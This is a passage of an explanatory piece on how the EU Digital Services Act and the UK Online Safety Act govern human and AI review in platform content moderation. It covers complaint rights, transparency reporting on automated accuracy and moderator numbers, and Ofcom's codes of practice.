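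People who reported a post that the platform then left up also have the right to complain, so the target of a coded insult can bring the post before a person. This protection is modest, because the Act doesn't say how closely staff must supervise an AI system that drafts the decisions, or how many complaints one person may oversee. A human decision can still be wrong, as it was when users appealed over the monkey emojis. EFF goes further than the Act, asking that human moderators decide appeals and that users can supply context.

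Meta guarantees that human reviewers will have the final decision only on appeals against disabled accounts. The Act's rule, which applies in the EU, also covers complaints about individual posts.

The reporting duties could reveal some effects of the change. Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report twice a year on how many human moderators they assign to each official EU language, those moderators' qualifications and training, and the accuracy of the automated systems in each language. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) follows these articles, and the company has moved its other transparency reports to the same twice-yearly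 schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform that dismissed most of its Croatian-speaking reviewers would therefore have to report the lower number. But the Act sets no minimum number of reviewers and no maximum error rate. The reported error rates also leave out violations that nobody recognised.

Very large platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year, including how their moderation systems affect those risks, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can use this duty to ask for better human review. In its preliminary findings on scam ads, the Commission called for Meta to train human reviewers to recognise scams, although Meta has said it wants AI to take over areas including scams.

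British law gives platforms more freedom to choose between human and automated review. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to use proportionate systems to take illegal content down quickly once they know about it, and to run a complaints procedure that leads to appropriate action. It does not generally require a person to decide complaints. Section 192 expressly allows for judgments by human moderators, automated systems or both, and makes that choice relevant to what information a platform can reasonably be expected to have.

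Under that section, a platform must treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available to it gives reasonable grounds to infer an offence, including the intent behind it. A coded offer that nobody could be expected to understand may not meet this test. If a user's report or the replies explain the code, the platform has that information and must consider it, even if its AI system read only the post.

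The regulator, Ofcom, says in its codes of practice that larger or riskier platforms should give their moderation teams enough resources, train them and take account of the languages their British users speak. It also recommends that people review an appropriate proportion of the matches found by software that checks uploads against known child abuse images. Platforms may protect users in other ways if they can show that these meet the Act's duties, so the codes don't prevent a company from replacing most of its reviewers. UK data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. That could help someone who loses an account they depend on for income, but it wouldn't help a person harmed by a disguised post that the AI approved.
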